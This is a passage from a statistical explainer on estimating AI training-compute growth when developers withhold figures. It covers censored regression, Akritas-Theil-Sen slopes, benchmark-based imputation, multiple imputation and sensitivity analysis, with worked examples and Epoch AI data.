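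The standard variance formula gives a 90% interval of about 2.8× to 4.4× for this fit. The formula uses only the scatter of the exact values, so it makes no allowance for the arbitrary placement of the last quarter of the weight. That placement matters. If the analyst puts it at a deviation of d, the first-step slope is 0.506 + d/8:

| Assumed deviation of A and B | First-step slope | Growth per year |
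|---|---|---|
| +0.325 (the convention) | 0.546 | 3.5× |
| +0.5 | 0.568 | 3.7× |
| +1.0 | 0.631 | 4.3× |

If the hardware ceiling of 26.89 is used as an upper bound on model B's compute, Turnbull's estimator puts the whole quarter between +0.325 and +0.709, which limits the first-step slope to between 0.546 and 0.594. The same range applies to A, although A has no ceiling, because the method assumes that both deviations come from the same distribution, and the overlap of their ranges is the most likely place for them. Growth is then between 3.5× and 3.9× a year, and the data don't favour either end.

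Unreported frontier models will often produce this case. If developers withhold figures mainly for their largest models, most of the exact values come from models near or below the trend. The fitted line is also lower than it would be with the withheld models included, so their bounds are further above it. A bound low enough to have many exact values above it avoids the problem but adds little to the estimate, because the average of those values is close to the line.

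A larger dataset may contain a few exact values above the bounds, but the result then depends heavily on those few. If the only exact value above a group of recent bounds were an outlier such as AlphaGo Zero, Buckley-James regression would place every model in the group as far above the trend as that outlier.

### The Akritas-Theil-Sen slope

In the example, a quarter of the weight is unplaced, but the median deviation is still well determined because half of the weight lies at or below −0.064 and the next exact value is +0.142. An estimator based on medians and rankings can therefore avoid most of the problem.

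For exact values, the Theil-Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Akritas, Murphy and LaValley adapted it to censored data in 1995. *Permutation procedures with censored data* (Lim, 2006) gives their equation, which uses only pairs whose order is known. For a trial slope b, the analyst subtracts b·t, where t is the release date, from each log compute value or bound, then compares every pair of models with different release dates. The order is known if the smaller result is exact, even if the larger one is a lower bound. If the smaller result is a lower bound, its true value could be above or below the other model's, so the pair does not count. The estimate is the slope at which the later model's result is larger in as many pairs as it is smaller.

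In the example, a trial slope of 0.54 gives 14 pairs in which the later model is larger and 11 in which it is smaller. At 0.56 the counts are 10 and 13, and two pairs are no longer counted. The second count overtakes the first at 0.55, so the estimated growth is 3.5× a year. Software finds this point by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The *cenken* routine described in R Documentation then sets the intercept to the median deviation, which it calculates with Turnbull's method.

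| Method | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, six exact values | 0.506 | 3.2× |
| Theil-Sen, six exact values | 0.500 | 3.2× |
| Buckley-James, repeated until it settles | 0.550 | 3.5× |
| Akritas-Theil-Sen | 0.550 | 3.5× |
| Censored regression, normal scatter, estimated spread | 0.563 | 3.7× |

The two survival-style estimators give the same result, but the Akritas-Theil-Sen slope is much safer here. If A and B had exact compute figures, the Theil-Sen slope through all eight models would be between 0.550 and 0.592, or 3.5× to 3.9× a year, however far those figures were above their bounds, whereas the least-squares slope could rise without limit.

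This stability is a drawback for anyone interested in the frontier, because the estimator describes how compute grows for the typical release. A model at ten times the trend counts the same as one at twice the trend, so a large jump by a few leading developers would barely change the slope.

### Whether the bound reveals anything further

All these estimators, as well as the normal-model fit, assume independent censoring. In Miller and Halpern's version, each observation's censoring point is statistically independent of its true value, given the explanatory variables. For compute, this means a bound should give no information about a model's training compute except that the compute exceeds the bound.

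Miller and Halpern use data on heart-transplant patients at Stanford, for whom the assumption is reasonable. Patients still alive in February 1980 were censored on that date, which had nothing to do with how long any of them would live. Compute data have no equivalent end-of-study date, so whether the assumption holds depends on how developers decide what to disclose and how analysts find their bounds.

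The assumption nearly holds when a developer stops publishing compute for all its models at once, provided the analyst records the developer as well as the date. But that decision puts no bound on the models' compute, so the values are missing until other evidence is found.

A developer that withholds every figure above a fixed threshold also satisfies this condition, if the analyst knows the threshold and enters it as the bound. A laboratory's detection limit works the same way. However, the upper tail of the data then has no exact values unless other developers publish some.

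Most real bounds come from evidence about the particular model, such as its cost, so they tend to be higher for larger models. Suppose an analyst can always establish that a model used at least half its true compute, so that each bound is 0.3 below the true value on the log scale. A small model with a true deviation of −0.4 then has a bound of −0.7. All six exact deviations in the example are above that bound, and they average zero, so the estimator places the model on the line, which is 0.4 too high. A large model with a true deviation of +0.7 has a bound of +0.4, and the usual convention leaves it there, which is 0.3 too low. If most recent bounds belong to large models, the estimated growth rate will be too low.

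An analyst can't detect this dependence from the bounds and exact figures alone, but could look for it in models whose compute became known later. For each model, the analyst would set a bound from the evidence available at release, then check how far the true value exceeded it.

The estimators also pool deviations across dates and developers, so an open model from 2021 affects the estimate of how far a closed model from 2026 might lie above the trend. Dropping the assumption of normality therefore doesn't solve the problem of a changing spread, which Uh and colleagues note also affects tobit regression.

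### How the estimators compare in other fields

Miller and Halpern's comparison shows how much uneven censoring can distort estimates. They related the logarithm of survival time to age at transplant and a tissue-mismatch score for 157 patients, of whom 55 (35%) were still alive. A larger share of the younger patients were censored, much as a larger share of the most recent models are censored in compute data.

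Buckley-James regression gave a slope of −0.015 per year of age, with a standard error of 0.008. An estimator by Koul, Susarla and Van Ryzin gave +0.024, implying that older patients lived longer. That method sets censored values to zero and scales up the exact ones to compensate, which assumes that censoring is equally likely at every age. Miller's own earlier estimator, which is also sensitive to the pattern of censoring, alternated between slopes of −0.001 and zero. The authors preferred Buckley-James and Cox regression. Cox regression models the risk of death at each moment, so it doesn't directly provide a growth factor.

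Even the preferred methods gave results that depended on the assumed shape of the trend. When the trend was assumed to be linear in age, the Cox estimate was more than 2.5 standard errors from zero, while the Buckley-James estimate was less than two. The estimates agreed much better after Miller and Halpern added a squared age term and removed five patients who had survived for less than ten days. A change in the growth rate of compute could cause a similar disagreement between methods.

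Heller and Simonoff (1990), in *A comparison of estimators for regression with a censored response variable*, also preferred Buckley-James regression to the alternatives, but found that relative performance depended on the steepness and strength of the trend and on the range and distribution of the censoring points. Isobe, Feigelson and Nelson (1986), in *Statistical methods for astronomical data with upper limits. II*, concluded from simulations that survival analysis reliably detects correlations between luminosities in different bands. That result is less useful here because compute has clearly grown, and measuring how fast is harder than detecting a correlation.

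Lim tested the Akritas-Theil-Sen slope on simulated data, following designs from the 1995 paper. The true slope was 1.5 and about half of the outcomes were right-censored. In one design the censoring points rose in parallel with the trend, and in the other they stayed constant. The table gives the average estimate over 100 datasets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Sample size | Limits parallel to the trend | Fixed limit |
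|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.497 (0.036) | 1.391 (0.051) |
| 30 | 1.496 (0.050) | 1.290 (0.090) |
| 20 | 1.494 (0.064) | 1.271 (0.107) |

The fixed limit is like a dataset where all we know about each unreported model is that its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates under the fixed limit are 7% to 15% too low. With a true slope of 0.5 and a sample of 50, the average estimate was only 0.16.

These errors are larger than the theory suggests. The order of a pair is known when the smaller deviation lies below both censoring points. This condition is the same for both observations, so at the true slope the two possible orders should be equally common, whether or not the limit is fixed. The errors may come from how Lim programmed the estimator, which makes the results weaker evidence that the method underestimates growth. They are still a reason to simulate one's own pattern of bounds before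 relying on it.

On real data, the choice of estimator has often mattered less than sampling error. Lim also reanalysed 52 Seyfert galaxies, which have bright, active centres, to relate their radio power to their carbon monoxide emission. Only 23 had exact values for both. The Akritas-Theil-Sen slope was 0.52, and five other estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.61. Lim calls these slopes significantly smaller than an earlier published value of 0.74, but his 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.76 includes that value.

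*ROSAT X-ray observations of 3CRR radio sources* also reports similar slopes from Buckley-James, Akritas-Theil-Sen and a third method that bins the data. It describes the results as most doubtful where upper limits dominate. In one such group, the observers convincingly detected a central X-ray source in only 7 of 30 galaxies. Costa's audit has a compute figure for 8 of 27 closed models, a similar proportion.

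Small samples are also a problem. According to *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data*, a study of chromium in mineral water, Kaplan-Meier performs poorly when more than half of the values are censored or fewer than eight are exact. The nine-model example has six exact values, and a trend for a single closed developer might have fewer.

Standard versions of these methods also treat every exact value as equally reliable and every bound as sharp. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (2012) left them out of its performance comparisons because detection limits in astronomy are usually not sharp. Near the limit, astronomers miss some bright objects and detect some faint ones. In compute data, these methods could shift the weight of several censored models onto a speculative estimate that is wrong by a factor of 30.

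### Time as the outcome

Survival analysis can also treat time as the outcome, as it does in medicine. The analyst picks a compute threshold and estimates when a model first passed it. This approach suits questions about regulation and makes good use of weak bounds. For example, knowing that GPT-4.1 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to show that it passed a 10²⁵ threshold, though it helps little in estimating the slope of the frontier.

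The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset is Grok-3, from February 2025. If an earlier model passed the threshold but was not recorded as doing so, the true date is left-censored, meaning it is known only to be no later than February 2025. Epoch AI thinks the largest models at any given time are probably publicly known, which makes a secret earlier model less likely, but a publicly known model may still have no compute figure. Models are also released after they are trained, so even the first model to pass the threshold did so before its recorded date.

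An earliest possible date would turn this into an interval. To find that date, the analyst could look for the last month in which no developer had enough chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Turnbull's estimator could then combine such intervals for several thresholds or regions.

A growth rate based on threshold dates is sensitive to individual models. In the nine-model example, the models with exact figures first pass 24.0 in year 1 and 26.0 in year 5, which implies growth of 3.2× a year. Model A passed 26.0 in year 4, and including it raises the estimate to 4.6× a year.

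Growth rates estimated from real dates are just as sensitive to unreported models. If GPT-4 (March 2023) was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3 the first above 10²⁶, the highest threshold passed rose tenfold in 23 months, or 3.3× a year. If an unreported model had passed 10²⁶ six months before Grok-3, the rate would be 5.1× a year. The dates also don't reflect how far each model exceeded its threshold. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models, 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, imply growth of 5.0× a year even without an unreported model.

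Applying Kaplan-Meier to developers avoids some of these difficulties. The outcome is the date each developer first released a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers that have not done so are right-censored at the date of the analysis. That date is the same for every developer and unrelated to their plans, so the independence assumption is much easier to defend. The assumption fails for developers whose largest model has no compute figure, because they may already have passed the threshold. Counting these developers as still below the threshold would make large-scale training appear to spread more slowly than it did.

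## Filling in compute from other evidence

Model C in the nine-model example has no bound on its compute, so it adds nothing to a censored regression or a survival-style fit. For a real model like C, an analyst may have related evidence, such as benchmark scores or the developer's total computing capacity. The analyst can use that evidence to impute plausible compute values. This helps only if the evidence includes more than the release date, because values drawn from the fitted trend line alone reproduce the same slope with added random noise.

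### Operation counts and chip time

The most reliable estimates come from training details. Epoch AI counts operations when it can, which for a language model means using the parameters-times-tokens formula given earlier. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the formula includes only the active parameters.

The alternative is to multiply chip time by speed and utilisation, as for the hardware ceiling earlier. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took about 2,500 days of training on a single V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gives

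2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10²², which is why Epoch AI prefers operation counts.

For closed models, at least one input to the compute estimate is usually a guess. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a personal blog post, describes a way to approximate a model's parameter count by testing it on obscure facts. The number of training tokens must still be estimated separately. If an analyst knows each quantity to within a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, the product is accurate to within a factor of about 4.7.

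### From benchmark scores to compute

When developers disclose too little for either calculation, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores. Language models trained with more compute generally score higher, and the relationship on a single benchmark tends to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom and top of the scale. Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models with known compute and for those without.
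2. Fit a sigmoid of score against log compute for each benchmark.
3. Read each curve in reverse, to find the compute that corresponds to an unreported model's score.
4. Take the median of these values across all available benchmarks.

If p is the score as a share of the achievable range and x is log10 compute, a simple sigmoid and its inverse are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1/k) · ln(p / (1 − p))

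where m is the log compute at which a model reaches half of the range and k is the steepness. Take an invented benchmark with m = 25 and k = 1.5. A score of 60% implies 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 62% implies about 14% more. Between 93% and 95%, the same two-point difference raises the estimate by about 70%. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved are therefore poor evidence about those models' compute.

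Real benchmarks can be less informative than this one even in the middle of the range. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rise by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a five-point change in score, which a different prompt might cause, changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.6. Taking the median across benchmarks reduces the effect of one odd score, but not of an error common to all of them.

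Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating them from the rest.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to be useful when compute grows 5× a year, but the test produced only seven estimates. Five were too high, and the geometric mean of all seven was about 1.4 times the truth. The estimate for Llama-3 405B also depended on which other models Epoch AI left out. It rose from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Epoch AI removed the whole Llama-3 family instead of only that model.

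All the models in the test have open weights, whereas the models that need estimates are closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, allows a rough independent check. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute from benchmarks is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The earlier conversion from cost to compute gave 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $20 million to $50 million, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

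### Better algorithms look like more compute

Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outscore older ones trained with the same amount of compute. A curve fitted to the older models will therefore overestimate the compute of the newer ones, and the error grows with time.

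If efficiency improves 3× a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, the error grows by 0.48 log10 units a year. For example, if compute really rises 4× a year and an analyst imputes every recent value from a fixed set of curves, the imputed values will rise 12× a year.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama-3 family. This lowers the estimates for models of about that age but doesn't stop later ones from drifting upwards. The analyst can subtract the expected gain, but has to know how large it is. Suppose model C's scores imply a log compute of 26.68 on curves fitted to models a year older:

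| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Corrected log compute for C |
|---|---|
| 2× | 26.38 |
| 3× | 26.20 |
| 6× | 25.90 |
| 44× | 25.04 |

The last row uses a result from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Gains in catching up with existing models may be larger than gains at the frontier, so 44× is probably too large a correction for a frontier model. Even without that row, the corrected estimates for a model one year newer than the curves differ by a factor of three.

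### Reasoning models and circular results

Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute they use to answer can raise their scores, so a high score need not mean a large training run. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

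Scores can even put models in the wrong order by compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues, from uncertain figures for OpenAI's spending, that a newer and stronger model took less compute than its predecessor. Models with similar scores can also differ widely in compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶, so a method that inferred similar compute from similar scores would be wrong by a factor of about three for one of them, or by a smaller factor for both.

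Compute estimates made from benchmark scores also can't be used to study how compute affects those scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies, and its database records the estimation method, so they are easy to remove. Forecasters who estimate compute growth from rising scores and then use it to predict future scores are counting the same evidence twice.

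Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't in itself create this circularity. For example, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes no relationship between training compute and performance. An analyst could use such an index instead of separate curves. For reasoning models, though, the Capabilities Index has the same weakness as individual scores. It uses each model's highest score across settings, including how long the model thinks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

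### What is available for 2026 models

Epoch AI does not appear to have applied the benchmark method to the leading closed models of 2026. Its documentation illustrates the method with models from 2024, and its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025. In May 2026, the newest *Changelog* entry was from July 2025 and concerned the documentation's scope. As of early December 2026, *Our latest work* lists recent studies of chips, spending and inference capacity, but none that gives training compute for a 2026 model. Some speculative entries in the database may still rest on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's interactive charts omit models without any estimates, so readers can't see how many are missing.

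This caution seems right, since most leading models now reason and the calibration models are getting old. Two other kinds of evidence could help.

A developer's total compute can be used to estimate how much went into training its released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, only about 10% of the company's research and training budget went to the final runs of released models. If growth was smooth and the 10% still held, OpenAI's final runs in 2025 used the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s for a year. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Because the 10% comes from one company in one year, this figure is the centre of a wide distribution, not a bound.

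The other is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for its models up to GPT-6.2. Pretraining loss avoids the problem with reasoning models because it is measured before any reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* had already converted loss into the compute that an optimally balanced model would need to reach it.

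Better algorithms and data also lower loss, and loss changes with the tokenizer, which splits text into units. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. If efficiency improved 3× a year, equal losses would mean that pretraining GPT-5.2 took about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, which is hard to believe of a leading model. The losses may not be comparable, since OpenAI changed tokenizers between the two models, or the assumed efficiency gain may be wrong for OpenAI.

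### Why one value per model is not enough

An analyst who fills in a single value and fits the line as usual is treating a guess as a measurement. The slope may be reasonable, but its standard error is too small. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the gaps several times with different plausible values:

1. Draw a trend line and a spread from the range that the data support, and draw any other uncertain quantity, such as the yearly efficiency gain.
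2. Draw a compute value for each unreported model from the distribution that its evidence implies.
3. Fit the trend to the completed dataset, and record the slope and its standard error.
4. Repeat this m times, then combine the results.

Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, give the combined estimate. The slope is the average of the m slopes. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B

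where W is the average of the squared standard errors and B is the variance of the m slopes around their average. W reflects the scatter of models around the line. B reflects how much the answer changes with the values filled in, and the factor 1 + 1/m allows for the limited number of repetitions.

For the nine-model example, suppose C's corrected score-based estimate is 26.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36, which matches the errors in Epoch AI's test. The draws for A and B come from the trend's bell curve above their bounds, with a spread of about 0.3. Five illustrative draws give these results:

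| Dataset | A | B | C | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 26.0 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The average slope is 0.56, or growth of 3.6× a year. W is 0.06² = 0.0036. The slopes differ from their average by −0.04, 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 and −0.02, so B is 0.0050/4 = 0.00125. The total variance is

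T = 0.0036 + 1.2 × 0.00125 = 0.0051

and the standard error is its square root, 0.071. About 29% of the variance comes from not knowing the three compute values.

Filling in each missing compute figure once, with the average of its five draws, gives the same slope as multiple imputation, but with a standard error of 0.054 and a 90% interval for growth of 2.9× to 4.6×. Multiple imputation, with the usual adjustment for small samples, gives a wider interval of 2.5× to 5.2×.

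Five draws keep the arithmetic short but estimate B poorly. A real analysis should use 50 or more, which takes almost no extra computing time for a straight-line fit.

The draws for C above also use only its scores. A better procedure combines the scores with the trend, because a compute value far from the trend line is less plausible than one close to it. If the line predicts 26.45 for year 5, C's distribution would have a mean of 26.34 and a standard deviation of 0.23, instead of 26.2 and 0.36.

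### Errors that several models share

Drawing each model's value independently can still make the interval too narrow. If ten models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.36 log units, the standard deviation of their average error is about 0.11. But an error in the assumed efficiency gain shifts every imputed model in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. If the range of 2× to 6× a year is a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the gain is about 0.15 log units for each year since calibration. The analyst should therefore draw one efficiency gain per completed dataset and apply it to every imputed model in that dataset.

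Several releases may also come from a single training run. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tests what models know about dated events and speculates that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards share one pretraining run that ended around late December 2025. If so, imputing compute for each model separately would count one large run several times. Imputing the shared compute once, or keeping only the first release, would be better.

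### Bounds and the running top N

Known bounds limit the draws. In the table, A never falls below 26.0 and B never falls below 26.5. The simplest way to enforce these bounds is to discard any draw outside them and draw again. If the hardware ceiling of 26.89 applied to B, the analyst would have to redraw the values of 27.0 and 27.1. The same ceiling would hardly affect C, since it would exclude only about 3% of the draws based on its scores.

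Analysts who study the frontier have to reselect the running top N models in every completed dataset. In Epoch AI's comparison of China with other countries, for example, different filled-in values could change which models make each group's top ten.

The table shows this with N = 2. Model B qualifies in all five datasets. C qualifies only in datasets 2 and 4, where it is larger than A. The year-5 model with a published figure of 26.1 never qualifies, although it would if the analyst dropped the unreported models. When the top two are chosen separately in each dataset, the average slope is 0.62, or growth of 4.1× a year.

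Choosing the top N only once, using one compute estimate per model, would ignore uncertainty about which models belong in it. It would also favour models whose estimates happen to be too high. Draws based on both the scores and the trend reduce this bias because they pull extreme estimates towards the trend line.

### A parallel from carbon accounting

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, faced similar gaps when they estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developers disclosed:

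| Tier | What is known | How they estimated emissions | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and running time, or reliable compute | Direct calculation | 5–15% |
| 2 | Compute, but not hardware or running time | Regression on compute, power grid and chip type | 40–70% |
| 3 | Parameter count or less | Regression on parameters, or the average of comparable models | 90–150% |

A compute dataset would benefit from the same arrangement. It could put direct calculations, benchmark estimates and developer-level guesses in separate tiers, and sample from wider ranges for the weaker tiers. About half of the repositories were in the third tier before duplicates were removed.

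Filling in an average does much more harm to a growth estimate than to a total. If an analyst left out models A and B and gave model C the average log compute of the six models with figures, 24.92, estimated growth would fall from 3.2× to 2.4× a year, because a recent model would have received a value typical of the middle of the period.

Wang and colleagues tested their second- and third-tier methods on first-tier models by hiding some of the information about those models. The median relative error was 0.57 for the second-tier method and 0.99 for the third-tier method, and 90% of errors were below 1.20 and 1.92, respectively. They describe the third-tier result as accurate to within about 2×, but this is too generous, because an overestimate with a relative error of 1.92 is 2.9 times the true value. Underestimates can never have a relative error above 1, even if they are too low by a factor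 of 100. For the draws, an analyst needs errors on the log scale, which treat overestimates and underestimates equally.

The same test would work for training compute. The analyst would hide the known figures for closed models, impute them from the remaining evidence, and check how often the true figure falls inside the stated interval. Costa's audit contains only eight such models, all from before 2026.

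## Testing how far undisclosed compute could move the trend

Weighting and imputation usually assume that models without a compute figure used about as much compute as comparable models that have one. That assumption fails if developers withhold figures because of how much compute they used, and they have reasons to do so for both large and small models.

### Reasons to withhold a figure

Companies may withhold a large compute figure because it would inform rivals and regulators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates data on compute use as highly sensitive because they reveal how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. It notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covers only 10–20% of such machines, suggests that companies keep them private so that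 their competitive position stays unclear, and that Chinese companies may want to avoid US scrutiny. But it also suggests that some companies report only their largest machines, since these attract investors' attention, so secrecy doesn't always hide the largest values.

Developers may also want to hide that a model used relatively little compute. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Earlier GPT releases each used roughly 100 times more compute than the last, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up that pattern. Investors could take a much smaller figure as a sign that scaling had stalled, and competitors could use it to judge how efficient OpenAI's methods were. There is no direct evidence that either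 concern explains OpenAI's silence.

Leaving out models with undisclosed compute makes growth look too slow if those models rise further above the trend over time, and too fast if they fall further below it.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Suppose 100 models come out in the same year. Forty have compute figures, which average 26.0 on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two accounts of the other 60 fit these figures equally well:

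- The 60 have the same distribution as the 40, and every model had a 40% chance of having a figure.
- The 60 average 26.5, with the same standard deviation. A model at 26.0 then had a 73% chance of having a figure, and a model at 26.5 had a 14% chance.

Compute figures are missing at random in the first account and missing not at random in the second. Both accounts predict 40 figures with the same average and scatter, but the mean for all 100 models is 26.0 in the first and 26.3 in the second. Collecting more models of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the accounts.

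*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that any fitted model in which missingness depends on the unseen values has a missing-at-random counterpart with exactly the same fit. The proof splits the model into three parts: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, the distribution of the observed values within each pattern, and the distribution of the unseen values given the observed ones. Only the first two affect the fit, so replacing the third with the one that missing at random implies leaves the fit unchanged. In a compute trend, this means giving unreported models the same distribution as models with figures from the same date. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) builds on this construction and confirms that it preserves the distribution of the observed data.

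Molenberghs and colleagues stress that statistical tests of missing at random are valid only if the alternative model is correct. In the example, an analyst who assumes that compute for all 100 models follows a bell curve can reject the second account, since two bell curves with different centres don't add up to a single bell curve. But the rejection depends on an assumption about the 60 models whose compute is undisclosed.

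*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes partial exceptions, in which several variables have gaps and the model places testable restrictions on the observed data. When all release dates are known and only compute is missing, there are no such restrictions unless the analyst adds assumptions about the shape of the distribution or about what drives disclosure.

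### Shifting the unreported models

An analyst can still calculate how different the unreported models would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes as starting with a model that gives a single answer, then relaxing its more suspect assumptions and reporting how the answer changes.

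For a compute trend, the simplest version places every unreported model d log units above the complete-case line (or below it, if d is negative) and refits the line to all the models. Placing them exactly on the line would leave the slope alone, so the whole change comes from d:

change in slope = d × Σ_unreported (t − t̄) / Σ_all (t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the mean release date of all the models. In the nine-model example, t̄ is 3.22, the top sum is 4.33 and the bottom sum is 27.56, so the multiplier is 0.157. Setting aside the known bounds on A and B for now, the results are:

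| d | Compute relative to the line | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3× | 0.427 | 2.7× |
| 0 | 1× | 0.506 | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.584 | 3.8× |
| 0.61 | 4.1× | 0.602 | 4.0× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 0.663 | 4.6× |

Growth would therefore be 4× a year only if the three unreported models used about four times as much compute as the line predicts.

The multiplier depends heavily on the length of the period. If releases are evenly spread and every model from the final year is unreported, the multiplier is 0.19 for a five-year trend and 0.05 for a ten-year trend. With d = 0.5, a complete-case estimate of 5× a year would rise to 6.2× for the five-year trend and 5.3× for the ten-year trend.

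The standard error of the refitted slope is too small, as it is whenever each missing figure is filled in with a single value. An analyst can avoid this by using multiple imputation and adding d to every draw for the unreported models.

### Judging whether a shift is plausible

Known bounds can rule out some values of d. A and B are both at least 0.32 above the complete-case line, so d can't be −0.5 for either of them. If both were just above their bounds, C would have to be 1.03 above the line for growth to reach 4× a year. That would put C's log compute at 27.2, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If C's developer didn't have the hardware for such a run, growth of 4× would require A or B to be well above its bound.

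The analyst can also keep A and B in a censored regression and shift only C. With the spread held at 0.22, placing C at 0.5 below the fitted line gives growth of 3.4× a year, and placing it at 0.5 above gives 4.0×. When the analyst ignored the bounds and shifted all three models, the same two shifts gave 2.7× and 3.8×.

The scatter of the models with compute figures is a poor guide to d because it leaves out the models without figures. It makes a shift of 0.61 look extreme, at more than three times the residual standard deviation of 0.17. Closed models whose compute outsiders later estimated are more relevant. The line through GPT-3 and Grok 4 predicts a log compute of 26.44 for February 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for three models released that month put Grok-3 0.2 above the line, GPT-4.5 0.6 below it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.9 below it. If GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4.5, it was at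 least 0.9 below the line for its own release date.

Most of these deviations are negative partly because the line connects two unusually large models. The 1.1 log unit spread among the three February models is more informative. It makes a shift of 0.5 or even 1 plausible for a single flagship model. But an average shift of 1 across many unreported models would require nearly all of them to be far from the trend in the same direction.

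Benchmark scores can provide a rough check for language models. In the test described earlier, Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute estimates for these models were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 log units. That is accurate enough to cast doubt on a shift of 1 log unit, but not to distinguish a shift of 0.2 from zero, especially if the estimates share an error. For some image and video models, which had few standard benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated compute from measures of quality such as user preferences.

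The sign of d can also depend on the definition of training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final training run when it compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. It thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Mixing final-run figures with estimates based on total spending could by itself create an apparent shift in the trend.

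### Worst-case bounds

The analyst can also give each unreported model the widest compute range they are willing to defend, instead of choosing a shift, and find the lowest and highest slopes those ranges allow. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used worst-case bounds for survey data with missing values in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. From the 1990s onwards, Horowitz and Manski developed the approach for missing data. Manski and Tamer (2002) extended it to regressions in which one variable is known only to lie within an interval, without restricting where in the interval the true values fall.

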